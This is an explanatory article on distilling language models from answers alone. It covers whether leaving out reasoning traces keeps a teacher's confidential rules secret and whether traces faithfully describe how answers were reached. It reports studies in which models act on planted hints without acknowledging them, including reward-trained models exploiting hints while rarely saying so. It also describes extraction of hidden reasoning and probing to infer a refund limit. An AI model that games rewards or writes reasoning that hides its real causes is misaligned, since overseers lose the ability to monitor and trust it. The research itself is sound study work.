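# Distilling a language model without its teacher's reasoning: secrecy, faithfulness and what the student learns

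## What does it mean to distil a model without its reasoning?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. A developer collects the teacher's responses to many questions, then adjusts the student until it responds to such questions in much the same way. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a paper on making unwanted copying harder, traces the idea back at least to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues later showed that distilled "specialist" models could perform well in several domains.

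Distillation is common in industry. AI companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes. OpenAI offers business customers tools to do the same, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Distillation also lets a company copy a competitor's model without permission, and most of the public argument about distillation in 2026 was about that use.

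Many current teachers are reasoning models, which write out their working, often at length, before writing the reply that the user sees. This working is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A developer can train the student on traces and answers together (trace supervision) or on the answers alone (output-only supervision). Papers also call the second method rationale-free, response-only or answer-only distillation. A rationale is any written account of why an answer was given, including traces and explanations that a model writes after answering.

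### What the student learns to match

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer y to a question x. Call this p_T(y|x) for the teacher and p_S(y|x) for the student. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, a paper on language models in business software, write the standard training loss as the average, over the training questions, of

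KL(p_T(·|x) ‖ p_S(·|x)) = Σ_y p_T(y|x) · log [ p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x) ]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Because the teacher's probability weights each term, the divergence penalizes the student most for giving low probability to answers that the teacher often gives.

Suppose a customer-service teacher has written "Your refund is" and gives "approved" a probability of 0.9 and "declined" 0.1. A student that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of about 0.23, using natural logarithms. A student that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 has a higher loss, about 0.37, even though it picks "approved" more often. To minimise the loss, the student has to match the teacher's probabilities, not just its most likely word. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a student that matches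 the teacher exactly has a loss of zero, even where the teacher is wrong. Singh and colleagues likewise note that the student's target is the teacher's behaviour, which need not follow the true rule for the task.

A developer needs the teacher's probabilities to compute the loss exactly, but often has only its text. The usual substitute is supervised fine-tuning on sampled answers. The teacher answers each question once or a few times, and training raises the probability that the student gives to those answers, token by token. With enough samples, this is equivalent to minimising the divergence, because the average of −log p_S(y|x) over the teacher's answers approaches the divergence plus a quantity that depends only on the teacher. With one sample per question, the data don't show how often the teacher would give each answer. If the teacher approves a borderline refund nine times in ten,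 for example, the data contain only a single approval or refusal for that question.

### The forms the training data can take

Suppose an online shop's support model, the teacher, has a confidential rule in its instructions: approve refunds up to $180 unless the account had three refunds in 90 days. The shop now wants to train a smaller model to behave the same way without those instructions. This training is called context distillation.

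A customer asks for a $140 refund on a pair of boots with a loose sole. The question comes with the customer's account record, which lists three refunds in the past 90 days. The teacher replies: "I'm sorry about the boots. I'm not able to refund this order, but I can arrange a free repair." The student's training data can take four forms, which differ in what they add to this question and answer.

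| Form of training data | What it adds in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | Nothing |
| Question, summary and answer | "Checked the price and the account history. Decided against a refund and looked for another way to help." |
| Question, trace and answer | "Boots, $140. I'm to approve refunds up to $180, so the amount is fine. But this account has had three in 90 days, which is the exception. So no refund. I shouldn't mention the limit or the count. Offer a repair." |
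| Question and full probabilities | For every token of the answer, the teacher's figures for all the alternatives: after "I'm not able to", for instance, "refund" 0.85, "offer" 0.09, "approve" 0.04, and so on through the vocabulary |

A student trained on reasoning traces learns to write a trace before each answer, which takes time and costs money in use, while one trained only on questions and answers learns to reply directly. Without the trace, the boots example alone doesn't show whether the price, the product or the account history determined the answer. Singh and colleagues base a general argument about lost information on this kind of gap.

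Full probabilities carry far more detail than a single sampled answer, yet they still count as output-only supervision in the definition that Singh and colleagues give. What matters there is whether the student sees the pair (x, y) or the triple (x, r, y), where r is the rationale. They treat the teacher's answer as the end of a chain from question to rationale to answer:

p_T(y|x) = Σ_r p_T(y|r,x) · p_T(r|x)

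The probability of an answer is an average over all the traces the teacher might have written before it. In practice, the teacher writes one trace and then the answer, so a developer who records its probabilities gets p_T(y|r,x) for that trace alone. Once the support model has written "So no refund", the decision is nearly settled, and the recorded probabilities mostly reflect choices of wording.

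### Outsiders and developers

Some people have no choice but to train on answers alone, because they are outsiders who can reach the model only through its provider's service. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts unauthorised copiers, who typically see only a model's outputs, with developers who distil their own models or openly licensed ones. Those developers may be able to train on the teacher's internal probabilities or even its internal activations.

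An outsider can be a customer rather than an adversary. If the shop rents its teacher from a commercial provider, it cannot read the trace in which the teacher applies the refund rule, even though the shop wrote that rule.

Outsiders sometimes seek a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. The resulting text is a rationale written after the answer, not the trace that preceded it, but a student trained on it learns from more than answers alone.

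A developer that runs its own teacher has all of the teacher's reasoning traces and can leave all or part of them out of the student's data. It can therefore train students with and without the reasoning to test whether it is worth including, whereas an outsider has to work out how much can be recovered without it.

### What providers show, and why

At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their commercial models' answers and summaries of their reasoning, but withhold the raw traces. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summary, which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return only on request. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unread so that Claude can continue from it later in the conversation.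 Customers still pay for the whole trace, and a request that tries to get the reasoning included in the visible answer may be refused.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement. The customer pays for hidden reasoning tokens, can pass back encrypted copies of them, and receives summaries on request. In its example, the user asks for the capital of France. The summary is a short paragraph about keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." Google also returns reasoning in encrypted form, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), in which the security company Snyk describes a weakness in these systems.

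The exceptions are models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to handle the full traces from its open-weight gpt-oss models, and says OpenAI will not offer them for its hosted models "for the time being".

Encryption and refusals have not stopped every leak. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the amount of data harvested from Claude has fallen by around 90 to 99%.

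The motive for this is commercial. Anthropic argued in February that a competitor that trains on a leading model's output can acquire its abilities in a fraction of the time and cost. All three companies say that distillation lets rivals reproduce advanced capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story. Traces are an especially valuable part of a model's output because they show how it works through a problem.

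The companies also give a security motive. Anthropic warns that distilled models have been released to the public without safeguards to match their abilities, and that such models could do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* also treats copying as a safety issue and says that exact traces in particular should be protected for cyber safety. The worry is reasonable, but commercial interest would lead to the same policy, so the policy alone cannot show which motive carries more weight. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

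Two further reasons for hiding traces relate more directly to their contents. OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted to leave traces unedited so that its staff could monitor them, which made it reluctant to show them to users. A trace can also contain details like the refund limit, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* observes that extracting a trace "can reveal information withheld from the final answer".

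### Five motives for training on answers alone

Singh and colleagues, in an appendix to their paper, list five motives for output-only supervision:

1. Deployment. The developer needs a student that is cheap to store and quick to run.
2. Efficient data. A teacher can produce answers in bulk, and nobody has to design or verify rationales.
3. Safety, privacy and policy. Providers may withhold rationales for policy reasons, or the rationales might reveal sensitive internal rules or protected information.
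4. Format and faithfulness. Rationales can vary in style, and they may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.
5. Unavailability. Closed commercial models often do not release their traces, so the developer has to work with what is visible.

The appendix gives each motive two or three sentences and tests none of them. Some of the motives are also reasons for different things. The first is mainly a reason to want a small student, which can also learn from traces, although a student that skips the trace will answer faster. The second concerns cost. The fifth describes the situation of the outsider, who has no decision to make.

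The third motive conflates two meanings of "policy". One is a disclosure policy, a provider's decision about which parts of a model's output others may see or train on. The other is the set of internal rules the model follows, such as the shop's refund limit, which may appear in the trace. Either can exist without the other. The guide to Claude's thinking includes a sample request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Anthropic's disclosure policy withholds the raw trace even though the working is Euclid's algorithm, which has been public for over two thousand years. Conversely, a shop that runs gpt-oss on its own machines faces no disclosure policy, and its refund rule can appear in full in every trace.

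A disclosure policy determines what outsiders can see, but it gives a developer who already has the traces no reason to discard them. Two of the listed reasons do apply to that developer, because they concern the text itself. The secrecy argument is that a trace may reveal confidential rules, and the faithfulness argument is that it may misdescribe how the teacher reached its answer.

A reasoning trace can reveal a confidential rule and still misdescribe how the model reached its decision. The support model's trace may quote the $180 limit exactly but be wrong about why the boots were refused. Perhaps the customer's angry tone moved the model towards a refusal, and the trace cited the account history as a more respectable reason. Deleting the trace would protect the rule and avoid training the student on a false explanation, but it would also remove the only written statement of the rule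 from the training data.

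## Does leaving out the reasoning keep the teacher's internal rules secret?

Leaving out the reasoning keeps the text of a rule away from the student. It does much less to hide what the rule does, because the teacher's answers follow the rule and anyone can study them. The argument for secrecy has four steps:

1. The teacher works under a confidential rule, which is in its instructions or which it learned in training.
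2. To apply the rule, the teacher quotes or paraphrases it in the trace. The shop's support model wrote "I'm to approve refunds up to $180" before it turned down the customer with the boots.
3. Trace supervision trains the student to write such traces token by token. If 5,000 training examples mention the $180 limit, training makes that sentence more likely 5,000 times over.
4. Anyone who can read the student's traces, or can get it to repeat what it learned, can then read the rule.

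If the traces are left out, the student is never trained on the sentence that states the rule. Singh and colleagues claim only that training on responses alone avoids transmitting the traces, and that claim is sound. Some developers use the same mechanism for the opposite purpose, training models on traces that cite a written specification so that the models will recall it. Leaving out the traces also keeps the rule from people who never use the student, such as contractors who handle the training data.

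A shop that trains on traces could try to hide the student's own traces afterwards, as the large providers do with their models, but this works only while the shop controls every copy of the student. Leaving traces out of the training data doesn't keep a rule secret if the teacher states it in its answers. If the teacher tells a customer "I can only refund orders up to $180", the student will learn to say so too.

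### What a trace can hold that an answer leaves out

Traces can contain several kinds of sensitive material that a well-behaved model keeps out of its replies:

- the text of internal rules, such as the refund limit and its exception;
- other parts of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives a model, which might name suppliers or explain how to handle a journalist;
- personal data, such as a customer's address or medical history;
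- hazardous detail, as when a model goes through the ingredients of a poison before refusing to help make it.

Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, relays research that found personal data, login credentials and hazardous information in commercial models' hidden traces.

Open models make it easier to measure how often private material gets into traces. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, tested 13 models as personal assistants. They invented 20 users, each with 26 pieces of information such as name, age and health conditions. They also created eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and wrote one prompt for each combination of user, item and task, 4,160 in all. Each prompt contained the user's whole profile and asked about one item, which the model was to share only if the task called for it. They also instructed the models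 to write placeholders instead of private values while reasoning.

The models mostly ignored that instruction. Among eight reasoning models, the share of traces containing private data ranged from 19% to 78%, and was about half for six of them. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in roughly 1% of traces or fewer. The researchers read 100 outputs with a leak in the trace. In about three quarters of them, the model had simply stated the value it was asked about. For example, when the prompt asked about the user's age, the model began its trace by noting that the user was 34. A refund limit seems likely to leak in the same way, since the model needs the figure to reach a decision, although the experiment tested personal data, not rules.

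When the researchers forced three of the models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers became more discreet by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points. These figures suggest that leaving out the traces protects more when the teacher reasons at length.

Some of the reasoning ended up in the answers anyway. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 refused to give a user's age, then started reasoning again in the visible reply and wrote that the user was 41. Green and colleagues searched the answers for phrases that typically open a trace, such as "Alright,", and found them in 5.55% of answers on average and in 26.4% for the worst model. This is a rough measure, but a developer who deletes every trace and keeps every answer would still train the student on some of the reasoning.

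Newer models have the same weakness to very different degrees. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports tests with confidential records about third parties. Among models with a thinking mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, revealed protected information only in the reasoning. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 8B leaked records in 42% of its answers and in 65% of its replies when the reasoning is included, so deleting the reasoning would remove only about a third of the leaks. Olmo 3.1 32B Think leaked records in 50% of its replies but rarely in the answer, so deleting its reasoning would remove nearly all of the leaks.

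In both studies the private data came from the prompt, so removing the reasoning traces can leave private data in the training set. In the refund case, the customer's account record is part of the question. Developers usually train a student to predict only the response, so it gets no direct practice in writing the record out, but anyone who handles the training data can still read it. Context distillation, however, already keeps the refund rule out of the student's prompts, so once the traces are removed, no copy of the rule remains in the data unless an answer contains one.

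Green and colleagues also tried replacing private values in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. Answers became slightly more private, by 3.13 points, but the models' score for sharing what they should share fell by 8.13 points. A developer preparing training data can avoid this drop in the teacher's score by rewriting the trace only after the teacher has answered.

### How much the answers reveal about the refund limit

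Suppose someone collects 99 of the support model's decisions, all on accounts with no recent refunds, for amounts spread at random between $0 and $1,000. The model approves every request up to $180 and refuses every larger one. The limit must then lie between the largest amount approved and the smallest amount refused.

The 99 requests divide the range into 100 gaps with an average width of $10. The gap that contains the limit is wider, about $20 on average, because a fixed point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. The nearest request below the limit is on average about $1,000/100 = $10 away, and so is the nearest request above it. For n random requests, the expected width is about

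2 × $1,000 / (n + 1)

With 999 requests it would be $2. A person could often do better by guessing. If the model approved $171 and refused $191, the limit is probably $175, $180 or $190, because people tend to set limits at round numbers.

Someone who can choose the amounts needs far fewer requests. The model refuses $500, then refuses $250 and approves $125, so the limit lies between $125 and $250. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it from $1,000 to about 98 cents. Seventeen are enough to find the limit to the cent.

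This assumes that the model decides consistently and that the questioner can ask about any amount. A real customer can claim only for things they have bought, and the shop may notice several strange requests. Someone with a copy of the student faces neither obstacle, but would measure the student's limit, not the teacher's. If the student learned only from the 99 random decisions, its limit could fall anywhere in the $20 gap.

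The exception for frequent refunds is much better hidden. Suppose one request in 100 comes from an account with three refunds in the past 90 days. A refusal reveals the exception only if the amount is below $180, since the model would refuse a larger claim anyway. If amounts are still spread evenly up to $1,000, such refusals make up 18% of that 1%, or about one request in 556. A random sample of 99 requests from all customers has an 84% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, that refusal doesn't show whether the cut-off is two refunds or three, or whether the period is 60 days or 90.

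Anyone who suspects that account history matters can vary the number of refunds and their dates, and will soon find both figures. The clause stays hidden mainly because nobody thinks to test for it. A clause about something more unusual, such as claims made during a product recall, could stay hidden for years.

Some parts of a rule never affect an answer. The shop may have chosen $180 because disputes over larger sums had proved expensive, or because a manager liked the figure. The answers would be the same either way, so they can't reveal the motive. They may not reveal the rule's wording either. "Up to $180" and "up to 120% of the average order" give identical decisions while the average order is $150, and only a change in that average would show which one the shop uses.

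### Inferring written rules from choices

Few internal rules come down to a single number, as a dollar limit does, but researchers have built methods that use examples to infer rules about tone or about which of two replies is better. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of texts, each labelled with the one somebody preferred. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as preferring the more polite reply. The method merges near-duplicates, tests how well each remaining principle predicts the labels, and keeps the best as a short "constitution". A model then uses the constitution to try to predict the original choices.

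The researchers first tried the method on invented data with known rules. One set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary preferences: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the true principles. In a harder test, they reversed every label in a set of human judgements of chatbot replies, so the hidden rule opposed what language models normally favour. Principles inferred from 65 pairs let a model match 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% for a model without them. An owner therefore can't assume that an unusual rule will stay hidden.

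This method is less likely to reveal a rare rule. By default it discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of the examples, because such principles may not generalise. On the shop's data, that would remove the exception for frequent refunds. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that they can't confirm whether the people who made the choices used any of the principles.

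Some of the same researchers later measured how loose the recovered rules are. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) inferred principles from three collections of human preferences and could predict about 65% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. They then applied the same principles in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a vote across the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. A list that favours both accuracy and brevity doesn't settle what to do when the accurate answer is long, so whoever applies the list has to decide. Better-worded principles raised the agreement to 78%.

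Those preferences came from many people with different tastes, which makes them harder to summarise than the decisions of one model under one rule. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports a pilot closer to the shop's case, in which several parties share a public rule and each has private exceptions. Given the public rule and each party's past decisions, a leading language model decided 347 of 360 new borderline cases correctly. It also wrote out the rules it had inferred. With 30 records, these rules gave the right decision for 96.9% of all valid inputs.

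The exact rule was harder to recover. Two runs on the same records gave identical answers to a set of test cases, but their written rules disagreed on 450 valid inputs. In another part of the pilot, two open-weight models both omitted the same term when they tried to encode a party's exceptions. Their versions fitted every record, so checking them against the records could not reveal the mistake, but they made 1,575 errors across the full range of cases. A copied rule could omit the shop's rare exception in the same way and still match every decision that anyone has seen.

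Someone who holds a student's weights can learn more about how it makes decisions than someone who can only talk to it. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined language models fine-tuned to sort text into two categories, for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. It identified which words a model's internal activity pointed to, whether or not they appeared in the text, and built simple rules with those words as variables. Across six tasks, a rule with one variable reproduced 76.7% of a model's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 reproduced 88.8%. On the five tasks with enough usable words for a full comparison, rules built from internal activity beat rules built from words in the text by 19 points on average. These rules are approximations made of words like "worse" and "amazing", so they are unlikely to reproduce a confidential policy in its own terms.

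### The document that Claude recited

A model can also repeat rule text from its training even if its developer has published no reasoning traces. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing its character and values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss at first considered that the model might have made it up, but when he regenerated the response ten times, the only difference he saw was a dropped parenthetical remark.

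Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company "did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning). She said that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful". The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that the text set out an order of priorities, absolute prohibitions, and how far Claude should trust the businesses that deploy it. The text also described Claude as the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue.

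Anthropic had already planned to publish the document. In January 2026 it released a full constitution for Claude, which anyone may use without permission. The constitution has more than 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), over twice as many as the recited text. It contains almost all of that text, according to a post by Zac and Drake, two Anthropic employees. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude also uses the document to write training data for later models, including data meant to help them learn and understand the constitution.

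The episode supports the secrecy argument's claim that a model trained on the text of its rules can later recite that text. Claude reproduced it at length and nearly word for word. The episode also shows the limits of withholding reasoning traces, because Anthropic does not show Claude's raw reasoning and the text still came out in an ordinary visible reply.

By contrast, training a student only on Claude's everyday answers would never expose it to the document, so it could at best describe the behaviour that the document produced. But a developer who distils its own models may start the student from a model already trained on the rules. Training on outputs alone doesn't remove what the student learned earlier, so the developer has to check the earlier training as well as the new data.

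### Which secrets output-only supervision protects

The protection depends on whether the secret affects the answers, how often it does so, and where else it appears.

| What the owner wants to hide | With the traces left out |
|---|---|
| The wording of a rule, or the motive for it | Protected, unless an answer states it |
| A limit that decides many cases | Exposed to anyone who can gather enough decisions, or choose a few |
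| A clause that rarely applies | Protected until a case triggers it or somebody thinks to test for it |
| Personal data | Protected only if it is also absent from the questions and answers |
| Hazardous detail behind a refusal | Protected, if the refusal doesn't repeat it |
| Rules the student met in earlier training | Not protected |

The shop's most valuable secret is probably the $180 limit, since a fraudster who knows it can keep every claim just below it. Output-only supervision protects the limit least. It better protects material that would be embarrassing or dangerous to release, such as a manager's blunt explanation of the policy or a recipe that appears in the teacher's reasoning but not in its answer.

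The shop could also keep the limit out of the student. Singh and colleagues recommend that businesses store their rules in databases and ordinary programs, and use small language models mainly to turn a customer's message into structured information. The student would extract the price and look up the account, and a few lines of code would decide on the refund. Singh and colleagues mainly want reliability and control, but this design also means that nobody could get the refund rule out of the student, even if somebody published its weights. Customers could still work out the limit from the decisions, but the shop could then change it in a minute, without training a new student.

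## Do the teacher's written reasons describe how it reached its answers?

The teacher's written reasons sometimes describe how it reached its answers. A model's trace often leaves out what influenced the answer when the model could have answered without writing out its working, but the trace nearly always includes the working when the model needed to write it out. The faithfulness argument is therefore a better reason to discard traces for questions the model could have answered without them.

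### Faithful, correct and useful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process. Faithfulness is about what caused the answer, but it is easy to confuse with the quality of the argument.

Suppose the support model misreads its $180 limit as $130 and therefore refuses to refund the $140 boots. A trace with the reason "over the $130 limit" is faithful, although the reasoning is wrong. If the customer's angry tone made the model refuse instead, a trace that gives the account history as the reason is unfaithful, even though its reasoning is correct because the rule does call for a refusal.

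A trace can be useful for teaching even if it doesn't describe how the teacher reached its answer. A teacher that remembers that 17 × 24 = 408 might still write out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and the sum. The teacher didn't use this working to get the answer, but a student that copies it can learn to multiply. A faithful trace, such as "I remember that the answer is 408", would teach the student only that one product.

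Nobody can read a model's reasoning process directly, because the model computes with billions of numbers, many of them in parallel, and no readable text could list them all. Researchers instead change the prompt or the trace and check whether the effects match what they would expect if the trace were faithful.

### Planting a hint

The most common test plants a cause that the researchers know about, then checks whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it in four steps:

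1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Suppose researchers ask a model which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, and it picks carbon dioxide. They then add to the prompt that a Stanford professor, an expert in astronomy, believes the answer is nitrogen, and the model switches to nitrogen. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the hint presumably caused the switch. The trace passes if it contains something like "the professor is an expert, so I'll go with nitrogen". It fails if it contains only an argument that Mars lost its carbon dioxide to space, with no mention of the professor. If the model switches on 200 questions and 140 of those traces pass, its faithfulness rate is 70%.

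A failure means that something in the question influenced the answer in a way that the trace doesn't show. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes an early version of this test as rejecting the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. Singh and colleagues' formula already allows the question to affect the answer in other ways, because p_T(y|r,x) depends on the question x as well as the trace r.

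### How often traces mention the hint

Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models in early 2026. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to an answer suggested by a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation.

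The choice of judge affects faithfulness scores nearly as much as the choice of model. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same traces with a second method. It searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
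|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes it | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list it as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Almost every trace mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified the argument as not depending on the professor's opinion. For example, a trace might mention that opinion and then give other reasons for answering nitrogen. One method counts such a trace as faithful and the other doesn't. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave faithfulness rates of 94.8% and 74.8% on the same traces.

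More recent commercial models vary just as widely. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, each on 60 questions it could usually answer. They added a simple hint pointing to a wrong answer and measured how much more often the model picked that answer without mentioning the hint. The increase was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, so part of that gap may come from summaries that leave out a mention of the hint.

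These studies follow the design of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which made the problem widely known. Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in their traces less than 2% of the time.

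Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is nearly twice the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criteria were broader, and the model may have changed, so the difference doesn't show that traces have become more faithful.

Young searched traces and answers separately for words related to the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 55.4% of cases the trace acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. Answers often contain explanations too, so a developer who deletes unfaithful traces and trains the student only on answers may keep explanations that mention the real cause even less often.

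### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

A trace can mention all the right factors and still have no effect on the answer. To test whether a trace affects the answer, researchers cut it off partway and make the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of the trace as after all of it, the rest wasn't needed.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer, and had another model read the trace and report when it reached a conclusion. On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text gave one. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Their score compares how fast the probe and the reading model improve as the trace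 grows, and is zero when they improve at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU but 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. The difference was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in several model families. A model often moves from passing guesses to a firm answer in one step, well before the trace ends, and the later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

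A trace can be accurate even if the model settled on its answer before writing it. If the support model detects the third refund immediately and then writes a paragraph explaining it, the paragraph still gives the true cause of the model's answer.

Researchers can also alter a trace, rather than cut it, and let the model continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine of their models had solved. They altered each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, in seven ways. Some changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others inserted random characters, a passage from Wikipedia or a false mathematical fact. The model then wrote eight continuations of each altered trace.

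The models nearly always recovered. When a passage about slavery and the American constitution appeared in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", identified the passage as unrelated and returned to the problem. Paraphrasing a trace without changing its meaning caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. It reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% in ordinary traces to 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. For four of five models, an early paraphrase also shortened the trace by about 60%.

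A model could recover by ignoring its damaged trace or by reading it, noticing the error and correcting it, so the recoveries don't show that the models ignore their traces. The experiment measures robustness rather than faithfulness. The sentences of doubt suggest that the models corrected errors, and the effect of paraphrasing shows that the wording of the trace matters.

Researchers can also add text to the trace that the model did not write. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a hint at the start of the trace, as if the model had written it, and looked for answers that left out something the model would otherwise have included. The inserted text influenced answers, but the models did not acknowledge this when asked about the change. An explanation written after the answer can therefore be unfaithful even when the trace did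 affect the answer.

Different tests of faithfulness can give different results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava gave hints to three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, and at least 80% of the resulting traces failed the hint test for faithfulness. They then made each model unlearn individual steps of those traces. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could examine contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. They argue that many traces that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short account must leave things out.

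As further support, they point out that more attempts raise the chance of getting at least one trace that mentions the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model after 16 attempts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would mention it at least once in 16 attempts with probability 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A developer who collects one trace per question from such a model would get a trace that omits the hint 87% of the time.

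### Changing the question

A faithful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. We can test this in the refund case by changing the account record to show two recent refunds instead of three, while keeping the boots, the price and the angry message the same. Anyone who believes the trace will predict an approval. If the teacher still refuses, the trace left something out.

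*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-stage version. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. It then sees the explanation and guesses again, and any improvement is credited to the explanation. The predictor can be a person or another model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both kinds of predictor, and instructs the people to predict the model's answer rather than give their own.

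In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two Qwen models explained their own mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts, but the explanations didn't help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Boppana and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations did have predictive value, so the result may not hold for more ordinary questions.

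### Tasks that require written steps

Most hints in these experiments are so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything down. Defenders of traces reply that models can't complete some harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the "necessity to think out loud".

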